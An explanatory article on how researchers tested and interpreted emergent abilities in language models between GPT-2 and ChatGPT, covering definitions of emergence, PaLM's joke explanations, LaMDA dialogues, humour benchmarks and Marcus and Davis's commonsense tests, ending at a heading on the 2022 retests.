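# How researchers evaluated and interpreted emergent abilities in language models before ChatGPT

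## The models, the tests and two meanings of "emergent"

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a large body of writing to predict what comes next, and it can then produce text by predicting repeatedly. An emergent ability, in the loose sense, is something such a model can do that nobody trained it to do, or that smaller models of the same kind cannot do. The term spread between February 2019, when the company OpenAI announced a model called GPT-2, and 30 November 2022, when it released ChatGPT. In those years, models trained only to predict text began to translate, do arithmetic, solve word problems and explain jokes. Researchers disagreed about whether these abilities arrived suddenly as models grew, and about how much of the performance came from reasoning rather than recall of the training text. Newer models have since outperformed all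 the ones described here, but the arguments over how to interpret such scores continued.

### From predicting text to translating it

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next; GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257. The probability of a whole text is the product of these predictions:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

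Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. The measure of error is cross-entropy loss, the average negative log of the probability given to the correct tokens, and lower is better. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, counted in FLOPs, and a common approximation is six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists a similar figure, 3.1 × 10²³.

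A user supplies a text, called the prompt, and the model continues it. Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They gave the model some sample questions with answers, followed by a new question. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, GPT-2 answered "Charles Darwin", to which it assigned a probability of 83.4%. Asked for the largest US state by land mass, it answered "California" instead of Alaska, with a probability of 59.2%.

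The experimenter has to choose how to turn those percentages into an output. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so GPT-2 would output "California" every time. If the experimenter draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, about 41 of 100 tries will give some other answer, and a few of those may be "Alaska". A setting called temperature controls the randomness. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Probabilities of 60% and 40% become 69% and 31% at a temperature of 0.5, and 55% and 45% at a temperature of 2.

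A language model can translate without any added components. Radford and colleagues wrote a prompt of example pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence", then added a new English sentence and an equals sign. They used greedy decoding and kept the first sentence the model generated. After several such pairs, the most likely text to follow the last equals sign is French. If the model has also learned something about which French sentences match which English ones, the most likely French sentence is a translation. A system built only for translation estimates p(output | input), while a general system also has to condition on the task, estimating p(output | input, task). Words can describe the task, the input and the output, so a text predictor can handle all three as one string. To get summaries, the researchers put "TL;DR:" after a news article. Leaving it out lowered the score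 by 6.4 points on a measure of overlap with reference summaries.

The names for these set-ups come from the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). The paper calls a test zero-shot if the prompt holds only an instruction, one-shot if it adds one worked example, and few-shot if it adds several. In practice few-shot meant 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. None of these set-ups changes the model's parameters, unlike fine-tuning, the standard method until then, which typically trains the model further on thousands of labelled examples. The older paper used "zero-shot" more loosely, for any test without further training, so its translation experiment counts as few-shot by the later definition. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a task from the examples in the prompt or recognises one from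 its training, and much of the later argument is about that question.

### The models and who could test them

| Model | Paper or release | Parameters | Maker | Who could test it before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | OpenAI | Anyone, for the full model from November 2019 |
| GPT-3 | Mid-2020 | 175 billion | OpenAI | Users of OpenAI's online service, at first from a waiting list |
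| Gopher | December 2021 | 280 billion | DeepMind | DeepMind staff |
| LaMDA | January 2022 | 137 billion | Google | Google staff, plus a limited public demo in late 2022 |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 billion | DeepMind | DeepMind staff |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion | Google | Google staff |
| InstructGPT | Early 2022 | 1.3 to 175 billion | OpenAI | Users of the online service |
| text-davinci-001, -002 and -003 | 2022 | Largely undisclosed | OpenAI | Users of the online service |

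Ranking models by parameter count alone can be misleading. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, but DeepMind trained it on far more text, so the two models took a similar amount of compute to train.

OpenAI at first held back the full GPT-2, citing fears of malicious use, and released four sizes over nine months. It never released GPT-3. Users instead sent prompts to an API, a service that ran the model on OpenAI's machines and returned the text. In the industry column *GPT-3*, Dale (2020) reported leaked prices of $100 a month for 2 million tokens and $400 for 10 million, enough to deter most lone researchers. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) classes Gopher as fully closed and notes that the first GPT-3 service allowed only queries. Outsiders had to work out the sizes of the models behind that service from their test scores.

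Limited access to the models restricted what researchers could establish. A reader of the Gopher paper, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), could learn how the model did on 152 tasks but could not reword a question and try again. Dale observed that many of the impressive GPT-3 texts in circulation were the best of several attempts at the same prompt. A sceptic with API access could rerun the prompt and count the failures, but could not do this with a closed model. API users still could not search the training data for the test questions. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues pointed out in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) that experiments on small, freely available models were a poor substitute, because some behaviours had appeared only in models too large for a university to train.

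Even testers with access to a model might not know what kind of model it was. A base model is trained only to predict text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web. Instruction tuning is further training on instructions and good responses. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank GPT-3's outputs. It trained GPT-3 on the written answers, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and then used those predictions as a reward to adjust GPT-3 toward higher-scoring outputs. OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 and -002 more simply, on human-written answers and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. It later disclosed that text-davinci-002 belonged to a newer series, GPT-3.5, which users could not have known before then.

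"GPT-3" in a paper from 2022 can mean the base model of 2020, an instruction-tuned version of it, or a later system with undisclosed training details. The model names are also easy to confuse. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 has instruction training, but davinci-002, a later replacement for the original base models, does not.

Instruction tuning can matter more than size. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) gave 30 models the same tests under the same conditions, and text-davinci-002 was the most accurate. A 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic, also instruction-tuned, ranked in the top three, close to a 530-billion-parameter model without such tuning. These are only two models, and they may differ from the rest in other ways that their makers did not disclose. Still, if the 2020 model fails a question and text-davinci-002 gets it right, an increase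 in size is only one possible explanation, and perhaps not the most likely one.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

In the first meaning, an ability is emergent if nobody built or trained it in. Bommasani and colleagues define emergence as behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Their main example is GPT-3's ability to take on a task from a prompt, which its makers had not specifically trained it to do. This definition concerns where a behaviour came from, not the model's size or how suddenly the behaviour appeared.

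The second meaning goes back to physics and concerns what happens as a quantity grows. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws but denied that one could reconstruct the behaviour of large systems from those laws. For example, the ammonia molecule, a small pyramid, turns itself inside out some 30 billion times a second. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms obeys the same quantum mechanics but never does this. Anderson argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity and need their own research. He also discussed phase transitions, abrupt changes of state such as freezing or superconductivity, and noted that they are mathematically sharp only in the limit of an infinitely large system.

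The statistician Jacob Steinhardt brought this into the debate on language models. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, Steinhardt (2021) quoted the definition by Bommasani and colleagues and objected that it better describes self-organising systems, which tend to produce emergence, than emergence itself. Steinhardt instead defined emergence as a qualitative change in behaviour that comes from varying a quantity, as when ice melts. *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (Steinhardt, 2022), a blog post from January 2022, uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale, gradual or not, and "phase transition" only for the sharp cases.

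Wei and colleagues took their general definition from Steinhardt, with credit to Anderson, and narrowed it for language models, calling an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph of score against scale, performance stays near chance level, the score that guessing would earn, until some threshold and then climbs well above it. They called this change a phase transition, so the sharpness that Steinhardt had treated as a special case became part of the typical picture. They also argued that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models, a claim that gave the paper much of its force. This follows for the score on the graph, which is flat before the threshold, but not for every other measurement of the same models, and that difference later led to a dispute over scoring. They noted that the threshold could change, since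 better training data might bring out an ability in a smaller model.

The narrower sense became the more common one in the field. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) cites a survey of around 100 papers, most of which equate emergence with the discontinuous appearance of abilities as models or their training data grow. The 2025 paper objects that a jump in a test score does not establish emergence as other sciences use the term, where a system must also reorganise so that a new and often shorter description predicts its behaviour without the microscopic details.

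Translation illustrates the difference between the two main meanings of "emergent". OpenAI had filtered non-English pages out of GPT-2's training data, and a later check found only about 10 megabytes of French in the remaining 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-2 could still translate a little, which surprised its makers, so translation is emergent in the first sense. GPT-3's training data was 7% non-English by word count, but the model was still trained only to predict text. Brown and colleagues tested eight sizes of GPT-3 on six language pairs and described smooth improvement with size in every pair, with or without examples in the prompt. By that description, translation is not emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense.

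Yet *future ml systems will be qualitatively different* cites the same ability as an example of emergence. It points to a rise between 100 million and 400 million parameters from 5 to 25 BLEU, a score out of 100 based on the word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Brown and colleagues trained only two models in that range, with 125 million and 350 million parameters, so the steep rise rests on two neighbouring points. Both descriptions fit the data, since one covers the whole curve and the other only its steepest part, and with so few small models there is little reason to prefer either.

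Conversely, even a skill that researchers deliberately train may help only in models above a certain size. Wei and colleagues list an experiment in which researchers trained models to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit additions. Writing the steps helped only in models of about 40 million parameters or more.

### What an evaluator has to choose

Any claim that a model can or cannot do something depends on several decisions, starting with which task researchers use to test the ability. Translation, for example, covers several tasks, and GPT-3 was markedly better at translating into English than out of it.

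The prompt can matter as much as the model. Liang and colleagues found that details of few-shot prompting could move one model's accuracy on one test from 30% to 80%. The effect of a prompt can also depend on the model's size. On a test of guessing a passage's last word, Brown and colleagues recast the items as fill-in-the-blank examples, which raised GPT-3's accuracy by 10% and lowered that of their smallest model by almost 20%. The measured gap between the small and large models was therefore much wider with the new format than with the old one.

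The sampling setting also affects the result. Greedy decoding gives one fixed answer per prompt, while random sampling can give several different answers, so the evaluator must say whether the reported result is their average or the best of them.

The scoring rule determines what counts as success. Exact match gives credit only if the whole answer is right, whereas BLEU gives partial credit for overlap with a reference text. Multiple-choice tests can be scored without asking the model to pick a letter. Brown and colleagues usually compared the probability that GPT-3 gave to each option, averaged over its tokens to avoid penalizing long options. On three datasets, they instead divided each option's probability after the question by its probability after only the word "Answer:", to correct for phrases that are likely in any context. They chose this method because it raised scores on the development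 set, questions set aside for tuning.

Finally, researchers can compare a model's score with chance, a smaller model, a system fine-tuned for the task, or people. A comparison with people should test both under the same conditions. Brown and colleagues thought one-shot or even zero-shot tests were the fairest for this, since a person seldom gets dozens of worked examples first. GPT-2 answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. That was about four times the score of a baseline that always gave the most common answer for each type of question, but far below the 30 to 50% scored by systems that could look things up. Alec Radford, the paper's first author, who had thought he was good at trivia, tried 100 of the questions under the same conditions as GPT-2. He got 14 right but reported 17, counting three he said he should have got.

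## Published demonstrations: explaining jokes and holding a conversation

When Google introduced PaLM in April 2022, some of the most widely reported evidence of its abilities was its explanations of jokes. A demonstration like this gives readers an input and the model's output without a score, so they have to judge the output themselves. Readers outside Google also couldn't test PaLM on other jokes.

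### PaLM's explanations

Each prompt began with two jokes, each followed by an explanation. One joke was that kleptomaniacs always take things literally. The other was that you should borrow money from pessimists because they never expect it back. Google's researchers then added a new joke, and PaLM continued the text. The researchers used greedy decoding, so they could not pick the best of several outputs.

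To guard against recall, the researchers also wrote all the test jokes themselves, according to their statement quoted in The Next Web's *AI sucks at telling jokes — but it’s great at analyzing them* (2022). They said the jokes still "share abstract premises with existing jokes", such as wordplay and reversed expectations. One was a pun on "pod", which can mean a group of whales or a cluster of Google's chips. According to The Decoder's *Google PaLM*, neither this joke nor its explanation was in the training data. PaLM therefore couldn't have copied an explanation of the same joke, but it could have adapted an explanation of an older joke with the same structure.

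In another of the jokes, the speaker tries 10,000 random restarts of a neural network, faces an accusation of overfitting, and concludes that "no good seed goes unpunished". A full explanation has to cover four points:

- The last line is the proverb "no good deed goes unpunished" with one similar-sounding word swapped in.
- A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and each restart of the network uses a new one.
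- Overfitting means matching the quirks of particular data so closely that the result fails on new data.
- Someone who tries 10,000 seeds and keeps the best may simply have got lucky, so the accusation is fair.

PaLM called the joke a pun, supplied the proverb and explained what a seed is. But it wrongly described a good seed as one that produces a good random-number generator, and it did not explain overfitting. Readers who already get the joke can fill in the missing step. Because a demonstration has no marking scheme, whether this explanation passes depends on how strict the marker is.

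The example that attracted the most attention was a riddle about the difference between a zebra and an umbrella. The answer is that one is a striped animal related to horses and the other keeps off the rain. PaLM's output described this as "an anti-joke", with an obvious answer where the listener was "expecting a funny answer". Vice's *Google Is Teaching AI to Explain Your Jokes to You* counted it among the most surprising results. To explain the riddle correctly, a model has to recognise the form, detect that there is no pun, and avoid inventing one. The prompt made inventing one harder to avoid, because its first worked example explains a joke as wordplay.

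The research newsletter *PaLM, DALL-E 2, Chinchilla, Chain-of-thought prompting, Values and Culture in NLP* described PaLM as exceptionally good at explaining jokes, which its writer had not expected of current models. The newsletter also cautioned that anecdotes do not show that related tasks, such as detecting sarcasm, are solved, and suggested that the field might need more robust benchmarks.

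### The same prompts given to GPT-3

Soon afterwards, a reader of the PaLM paper gave the same prompts to text-davinci-002, which the reader called GPT-3. Before running anything, the reader promised to publish the first result for each prompt, however bad. The reader used the default settings, except for a longer output limit and a "best of" value of 10, which makes the service generate ten continuations and return the one the model gave the highest probability per token.

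GPT-3 did fairly well on some of the six jokes. In one, the speaker hears that a stepfather's poetry reading is on April 6th and moves a flight home to April 7th. Both models' explanations included the speaker's wish to miss the reading. In another, a couple are a good match because one gets excited at the smell of food and the other is ecstatic to see someone she saw five hours ago. PaLM's explanation was that dogs behave this way. GPT-3's explanation left out the dogs and described two separate jokes, one of them about a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist probably came from the worked example about borrowing money. On the zebra riddle, GPT-3 at first produced nothing. After the tester added "Explanation:", it produced an explanation in which zebras and umbrellas both protect people.

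The gap was wider on five questions that required chaining several facts. In one, Trevor has driven to see "the mountain with all of the heads on it", and the model must name the capital of the next state to the east. PaLM identified Mount Rushmore, placed it in South Dakota, named Minnesota as the next state and answered St. Paul. GPT-3 placed Trevor in Wyoming, named Nebraska as the next state and gave no capital. One commenter judged that GPT-3 had failed almost all of these questions, with perhaps partial credit on one about an aeroplane passenger.

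PaLM reached a sensible final answer on all five, but some of its steps were wrong. One question asked which country the weapon of a cartoon character comes from, and described the character as sharing a name with the painter of the Mona Lisa. PaLM correctly answered Japan, but it gave the Ninja Turtle's name as Leonardo da Vinci rather than just Leonardo. On the aeroplane question, it assumed that airliners usually fly at 300 miles per hour, which is far too low, and still got the right answer. PaLM would therefore score lower if its steps were marked as well as its answers.

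The comparison cannot show why PaLM did better, because the two models differed in training data, instruction tuning and decoding as well as in size. GPT-3's answers were also unstable. One of Google's jokes compares *War and Peace* with reviewing the "CL" for an intern's whole project. GPT-3 took "CL" to mean "cover letter" in this test and "command line" when a second person used the prompt "Explain this Joke:". It stands for "change list", Google's term for a set of code changes submitted for review. Even after learning this, commenters disagreed about whether the intern had written too much code, the code was terrible or the reviewer was just lazy, which makes it hard to mark a model's explanation of the joke.

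Commenters also argued about whether Google had selected the jokes. Selection could create a gap between two equally good models. Suppose each model can explain half of all jokes, and one model's success on a joke is independent of the other's. If researchers print only the jokes that the first model explained correctly, it scores 100% on the printed list, while the second scores about 50%. Publishing GPT-3's first answers would not correct for this, because the bias is in the list of jokes.

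According to the paper's protocol, the researchers wrote the "full exemplar prompts" before evaluating any examples and never changed them after seeing outputs. If that phrase covers the test jokes, the researchers did not choose them based on the model's outputs. But one commenter noted that the paper used "exemplar" only for the two worked examples and called the test items something else. This favours a narrower reading, under which the researchers could have tried many jokes and published only the best, though nothing shows that they did.

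Sceptics also select examples. *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, a set of tests from 2022, describes its results as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure". It leaves out about ten versions of one story that GPT-3 got right. Unlike most published demonstrations, it discloses this selection and gives some idea of its extent.

Two years earlier, a blogger had tried the same thing with the original GPT-3 in *Using GPT-3 to Explain Jokes* (2020). The prompt also contained two worked examples, but their explanations were a sentence or less, such as "Ark hives sounds like archives". In one new joke, someone chooses Gandhi as a dinner guest because it would leave "more food for me". GPT-3's explanation was that Gandhi was known for hunger strikes, which the blogger counted as a success. Another joke calls two actors from Tolkien films "the Tolkien white guys" in the cast of *Black Panther*. GPT-3's explanation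 listed their film roles but missed the pun on "token". For a long joke that depends on a double meaning of "bummer", its only explanation was that "G'day" is an Australian greeting. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.9 produced longer answers, but none of those published identified the double meaning. PaLM's explanations were better, but its jokes were different and the worked examples in its prompts were much fuller, so comparing the two sets does not measure progress between 2020 and 2022.

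### Conversations with LaMDA

The other well-known kind of demonstration was conversation. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, Agüera y Arcas (2022) published several exchanges with LaMDA, Google's dialogue model, and argued that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". As a vice president at Google Research, he had access to the model that outsiders lacked.

One pair of exchanges works as a small controlled test. Agüera y Arcas told LaMDA that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke". When asked what had broken, LaMDA named the bottle. When he said he had dropped a violin on a bowling ball instead, LaMDA named the violin. A simple rule such as "the thing dropped" or "the last thing mentioned" would give the wrong answer in one of the exchanges, and random guessing between the two objects would get both right a quarter of the time. In a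 longer exchange, Alice leaves her glasses in a drawer and Bob secretly moves them under a cushion. LaMDA correctly said that Alice would look in the drawer first.

In an endnote, Agüera y Arcas called the exchanges anecdotal but not atypical, and warned that LaMDA's replies were sometimes off-target or nonsensical, though he did not say how often. For each turn, LaMDA generated about twenty candidate replies, ranked and filtered them, and showed the user only the top-ranked one. This selection was legitimate because ordinary users would have benefited from it too, but it makes a comparison with a single random sample from GPT-3 unfair.

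The economist Gary Smith had published a contrasting article, in which GPT-3 gave confused answers to simple questions. The statistician Andrew Gelman could not tell whether LaMDA was the better model or whether Smith and Agüera y Arcas had each chosen questions to suit his argument. In *Hey, Google engineer! I need your help* (2022), Gelman proposed that each man put the other's questions to the model he had written about, three times each and with unchanged settings. Smith tried the LaMDA questions on GPT-3 and got unimpressive replies. Agüera y Arcas did not answer Gelman's two enquiries, so Gelman publicly asked any Google employee to run all 12 questions three times on LaMDA and send him the 36 replies.

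Gelman suspected that the published dialogues resulted from selection, editing or special tuning, but had no way to check. When Gelman asked for LaMDA with "no tuning", a Google employee replied that LaMDA was itself a tuned version of a more general model, and asked which of the two Gelman meant. Three runs per question would have given only a rough answer, because a model that replies well half the time will do so three times in a row one time in eight. Still, the swap would have separated the effect of the questions from the effect of the models, which was not possible with either article.

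In June 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine told *The Washington Post* that LaMDA was sentient and offered an interview with the model as evidence. Metz (2022) reported in *A.I. Is Not Sentient. Why Do People Say It Is?* that Google disagreed and eventually fired Lemoine. Metz compared the reaction to the "Eliza effect", named after a 1960s program whose users confided in it even though it mostly turned their statements into questions.

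Lemoine's questions may have produced some of the evidence. In *Large Language models and the reverse turing test*, the neuroscientist Sejnowski (2022) pointed to an opening question in which Lemoine said he assumed that LaMDA wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether this was true. The published transcript marks that question as edited. A text predictor is likely to continue a conversation on the terms the other speaker has set. Sejnowski proposed that such models act as a mirror, so an interview may reveal more about the interviewer than about the model. His evidence was three interviews, by Agüera y Arcas, Lemoine and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked GPT-3 nonsensical questions and got nonsense back. Because the interviews involved two different models, they could not separate the interviewer's influence from the model's. Sejnowski suggested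 a better test, in which independent raters would score the intelligence of many interviewers and of the replies they received, to see whether the two are correlated.

### Humour tests with scores

Measuring how often a model understands jokes requires many jokes, chosen before anyone sees the model's answers. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) uses jokes from 14 years of *The New Yorker*'s caption contest, in which readers write a funny line for a cartoon. In the matching task, a model must pick the right caption from five, the other four being finalists from different contests. In the ranking task, it must tell a finalist from a weaker caption for the same cartoon. In the explanation task, it must write out why the caption is funny. Language models that could not process images received written descriptions of the cartoons.

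The GPT-3 model they tested without extra training was text-davinci-002, the same one used in the informal comparison with PaLM. They added GPT-4 scores in 2023. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Matching | Ranking against the crowd's choice | Ranking against the editors' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Model trained on captions alone | 19.4 | 59.4 | 64.5 |
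| GPT-3, five examples in the prompt | 57.2 | 55.1 | 54.8 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned | 75.1 | 64.8 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4, five examples in the prompt | 84.5 | 73.3 | 68.2 |
| People, looking at the cartoons | 94.0 | 83.7 | 64.6 |

The model trained only on captions had no access to the cartoons or their descriptions. It scored at chance on matching, so GPT-3's 57.2% must reflect some use of the descriptions. On ranking, the caption-only model beat GPT-3 given five examples, so a ranking score somewhat above chance is not evidence that a model has connected the caption with the picture. People did worse than fine-tuned GPT-3 at predicting the editors' choices, which probably reflects the editors' particular taste more than a sense of humour.

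Crowdworkers compared pairs of explanations, one written by a person and one by a model. They preferred the human explanation to fine-tuned GPT-3's in 87.8% of pairs and to GPT-4's in 67.7%. Hessel and colleagues had also hoped to use GPT-3 to draft explanations for their collection, but gave up because too few were correct. One author wrote most of the human explanations and skipped cartoons they did not understand, which gave the human side an advantage. *New Yorker* cartoons are also a narrow kind of humour, and harder to explain than a typical pun.

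Later studies tested newer models, so they cannot establish how well PaLM explained jokes, but they indicate which jokes are hard for models to explain. For *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025) collected 600 jokes in four equal groups: puns on two meanings of one word, puns on similar-sounding words, internet jokes that need only common sense, and internet jokes about real people and events. One joke in the last group claims that new Teslas come with "an Elon Musk" instead of a new-car smell. To explain it, a model has to know that musk is a scent and that Musk runs Tesla.

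One of the researchers scored 4,800 explanations from eight models, rating accuracy and completeness separately on a scale of 0 to 5. GPT-4o did best, but no model could reliably explain all four types of joke. Completeness scores were generally lower than accuracy scores, so the models left out necessary details more often than they made false claims. PaLM's explanation of the seed joke had both faults. Two outside raters rescored 320 of the explanations and agreed with the researcher 80.5% of the time when the scores were reduced to pass or fail.

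The zebra riddle tested whether a model would invent a pun where there was none. *Pun Unintended* (Zangari, Marcuzzo et al., 2025) extended this test to 200 puns, each spoiled in four ways. For example, "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon" is a pun on "drag on", and the spoiled versions end in "wyvern", "prolong", "brag gone" and "tick". The researchers asked seven models whether each sentence contained a pun.

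The models often labeled the spoiled sentences as puns. GPT-4o, the best overall, correctly rejected only 33% of the versions with a similar-sounding replacement, such as "brag gone". Its best result on any type of replacement was 59%, compared with 50% for random guessing. All the models scored about 80% or more on random sentences without puns, so they were not calling everything a pun. Native English speakers examined 80 of GPT-4o's wrong answers and found that in 66, the sentence did not support a meaning the model had given for it.

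Familiar phrasing accounted for some of the models' earlier success. In a standard set of test sentences, 173 contained phrases typical of puns, such as "Old … never die, they just …", and 171 of these were puns. A model could label nearly all of these correctly by recognising the phrase alone. Zangari and Marcuzzo built a new set in which only half the sentences with such phrases were puns. When GPT-4o labelled a sentence a pun, it was right about 98% of the time on the older set and 80% on the new one.

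A more charitable reading of these results is that a model may take "brag gone" for a misprint, correct it, and then explain the pun the writer presumably intended, as some people might. The researchers raised this possibility, and acknowledged that language experts had not fully checked their new sentences and that some might contain accidental puns. In a small comparison on spoken puns, however, *Words at Play* (2026) found that human volunteers tended to make the opposite mistake, classifying puns as ordinary sentences. Some of the audio models matched people on certain tasks but did much worse on others, such as inferring what a pun meant.

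Jokes from real conversations pose another difficulty because the text may not contain everything that made people laugh. In *Re-defining Humor Data Objects for AI Humor Research* (2026), researchers checked 31 explanations generated by a model and accepted 17. Of the 14 errors, seven came from missing context, five from something not in the words, and two from names the model had not properly explained. When the transcript contained too little to support a complete explanation, the model often made one up. With only 31 cases, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 71%, but the check still provides an error rate, which Google's joke examples did not.

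Reviews of the field reach mixed conclusions. *A Survey of Pun Generation* (2025) cites work in which some models explained puns as well as people or better. *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (2026) warns that explanation quality varies with prompt wording, and that models can produce plausible explanations that are factually wrong. These findings are compatible because the best models can explain puns well without being reliable across prompts. GPT-4o and the other models in the 2025 studies are no longer among the strongest, so their scores do not establish the current limit.

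### From an example to a rate

One genuine example refutes the claim that a model can never produce a certain kind of output. After April 2022, nobody could reasonably say that a text predictor couldn't sensibly explain a newly written joke.

Estimating how often it will do so requires knowing how the examples were chosen. Suppose PaLM had explained all six jokes from the informal comparison correctly, and the six were a random sample of jokes of that kind. Its true success rate would then probably be above 61%, since a model with a lower rate would get all six right less than 5% of the time. If Google chose the six from a longer list after seeing the results, this calculation no longer applies, and the true rate could be much lower. Metz made a similar point about GPT-3, saying that of ten speeches in the style of Donald Trump, five might be very convincing and five nowhere close. Publishing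 only one of the good speeches would give readers the wrong impression, even if the quotation was accurate.

Likewise, a reader who saw only a few of GPT-3's correct caption matches would not know that its score was far above chance but far below people's.

One good explanation can't show how the model arrived at it. PaLM may have worked out that the zebra riddle lacked a pun, or it may have learned from joke websites to associate the word "anti-joke" with riddles that have literal answers. A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by changing the riddle to include a pun, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the explanation changes. Researchers disagree about whether even a model that consistently explained jokes correctly would understand them.

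Researchers still argue from single examples. *Jokes Aside* (2026) uses four numerical measures of humour elsewhere, but it supports its conclusion that models such as GPT-4o "clearly exhibit a capacity for humor understanding" with one joke that GPT-4o wrote and explained.

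## Collections of failures and what happened when they were retested

Sceptics of language models also published examples, but theirs were mistakes that no adult would make. In the best-known collection, from August 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested the original GPT-3 on everyday situations. Others later gave some of the same prompts to newer models, so the collection also became an informal record of progress.

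### The 157 runs of August 2020

Marcus and Davis reported in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (*MIT Technology Review*) that OpenAI had put off their repeated requests for access to GPT-3 while granting it widely to the media. A colleague with access, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts for them. They then published the full list of 157 runs, with a verdict on each output, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020).

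GPT-3 received most prompts twice, once at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) and once at temperature 0.7 with other settings that Summers-Stay preferred. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed continuations, which were either nearly right or barely possible.

One prompt begins "You poured yourself a glass of cranberry juice", and you then absentmindedly add "about a teaspoon of grape juice". The drink looks fine, you can't smell it because you have a cold, and you are very thirsty. The prompt ends with "So you", and GPT-3 continued with "drink it. You are now dead."

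In another prompt, you want to serve dinner in the living room, but the "dining room table is wider than the doorway." The prompt stops before saying what you do about it. GPT-3 continued the story by having you cut through the door with a table saw and remove the top half. Marcus and Davis pointed out that most people would tip the table on its side or take off its legs, and that a table saw cannot cut a standing door because the saw is built into a bench.

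The article concluded that GPT-3 had learned how words go together and nothing about the world. On this account, GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead" because similar phrases often follow "So you drink it" in stories. The full list supports this better than the single example, because it includes the same story with other liquids. At temperature 0, the drinker went to hospital after drinking bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, which counted as three successes, but died after drinking grape juice. Since the drinker came to harm with every liquid, the three successes may reflect the ominous story more than anything GPT-3 had learned about the substances.

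The full list also weakens some of the six failures printed in the article, because GPT-3 succeeded on at least two of the same prompts at the other temperature setting. In the other run of the dinner-party prompt, GPT-3 proposed taking the table apart. In the article, a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette veers off into the founding of the Cremation Association of North America, but at temperature 0 GPT-3 continued it sensibly.

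The totals do not give a failure rate, because Marcus and Davis had screened the prompts. They first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and discarded every prompt that the game continued reasonably. They kept no record of the discarded prompts. They also designed the prompts to be hard and included some near-duplicates. They called the totals "essentially meaningless" and urged researchers not to use the list to measure progress.

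About 80 distinct prompts survived the screening, and GPT-3 failed on roughly half. Its overall failure rate could be much lower, but there is no record of how many prompts were discarded. If GPT-3 would have handled every discarded prompt and there were 10 of them, its overall failure rate would be about 40 in 90, or 44%. If there were 800, it would be about 40 in 880, or less than 5%.

### What counts as a wrong continuation

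One blogger credited the researchers with publishing everything but thought that choosing prompts that had failed in AI Dungeon made even the individual results misleading. If AI Dungeon and GPT-3 had behaved identically, all 157 runs would have failed, so the share of successes depended partly on poorly understood differences between the game and the model. Random sampling would have added to those differences.

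The blogger also objected that many of the prompts had no right answer. In one, a diner without a spoon tries to drink tomato soup using eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner ask a neighbour to share a spoon, and Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. But the prompt was already surreal, since nobody drinks soup with eyeglasses, so a surreal continuation was a reasonable output for a program that predicts text.

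Marcus and Davis did not always mark consistently. They called it a non sequitur and a failure when a story about a cat at a mouse hole suddenly switched to a pig hit by a car, but a mild non sequitur and a success when a story about two people on a beach suddenly switched to someone called Carla.

But some of the prompts have a right answer. In one, your mother was in Barcelona and your father was in Tokyo when you were born, and the prompt ends with "so you were born in". "So" introduces a consequence, and only Barcelona follows. GPT-3 continued with Barcelona at temperature 0 and with Tokyo at the other setting.

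Surge AI's *Humans vs. Gary Marcus* ran a small test of the objection by giving some of the prompts to people. In one prompt, a defence lawyer finds that their suit trousers are stained but a stylish French bathing suit is clean. In GPT-3's completion, the lawyer wore the bathing suit to court. Of 15 people who completed the same prompt, six also chose the bathing suit, seven chose trousers and two avoided the question.

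Choosing the bathing suit is therefore not enough to show a lack of common sense. But several of the six were plainly joking, with remarks about contempt of court or the lawyer's career, while nothing in GPT-3's version indicated that the choice was odd. It would be better to mark answers on whether they show some sign that the writer noticed the problem. Surge AI sells human evaluations to the developers of language models, so it had a commercial interest in showing that such comparisons are useful.

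### The retests of 2022

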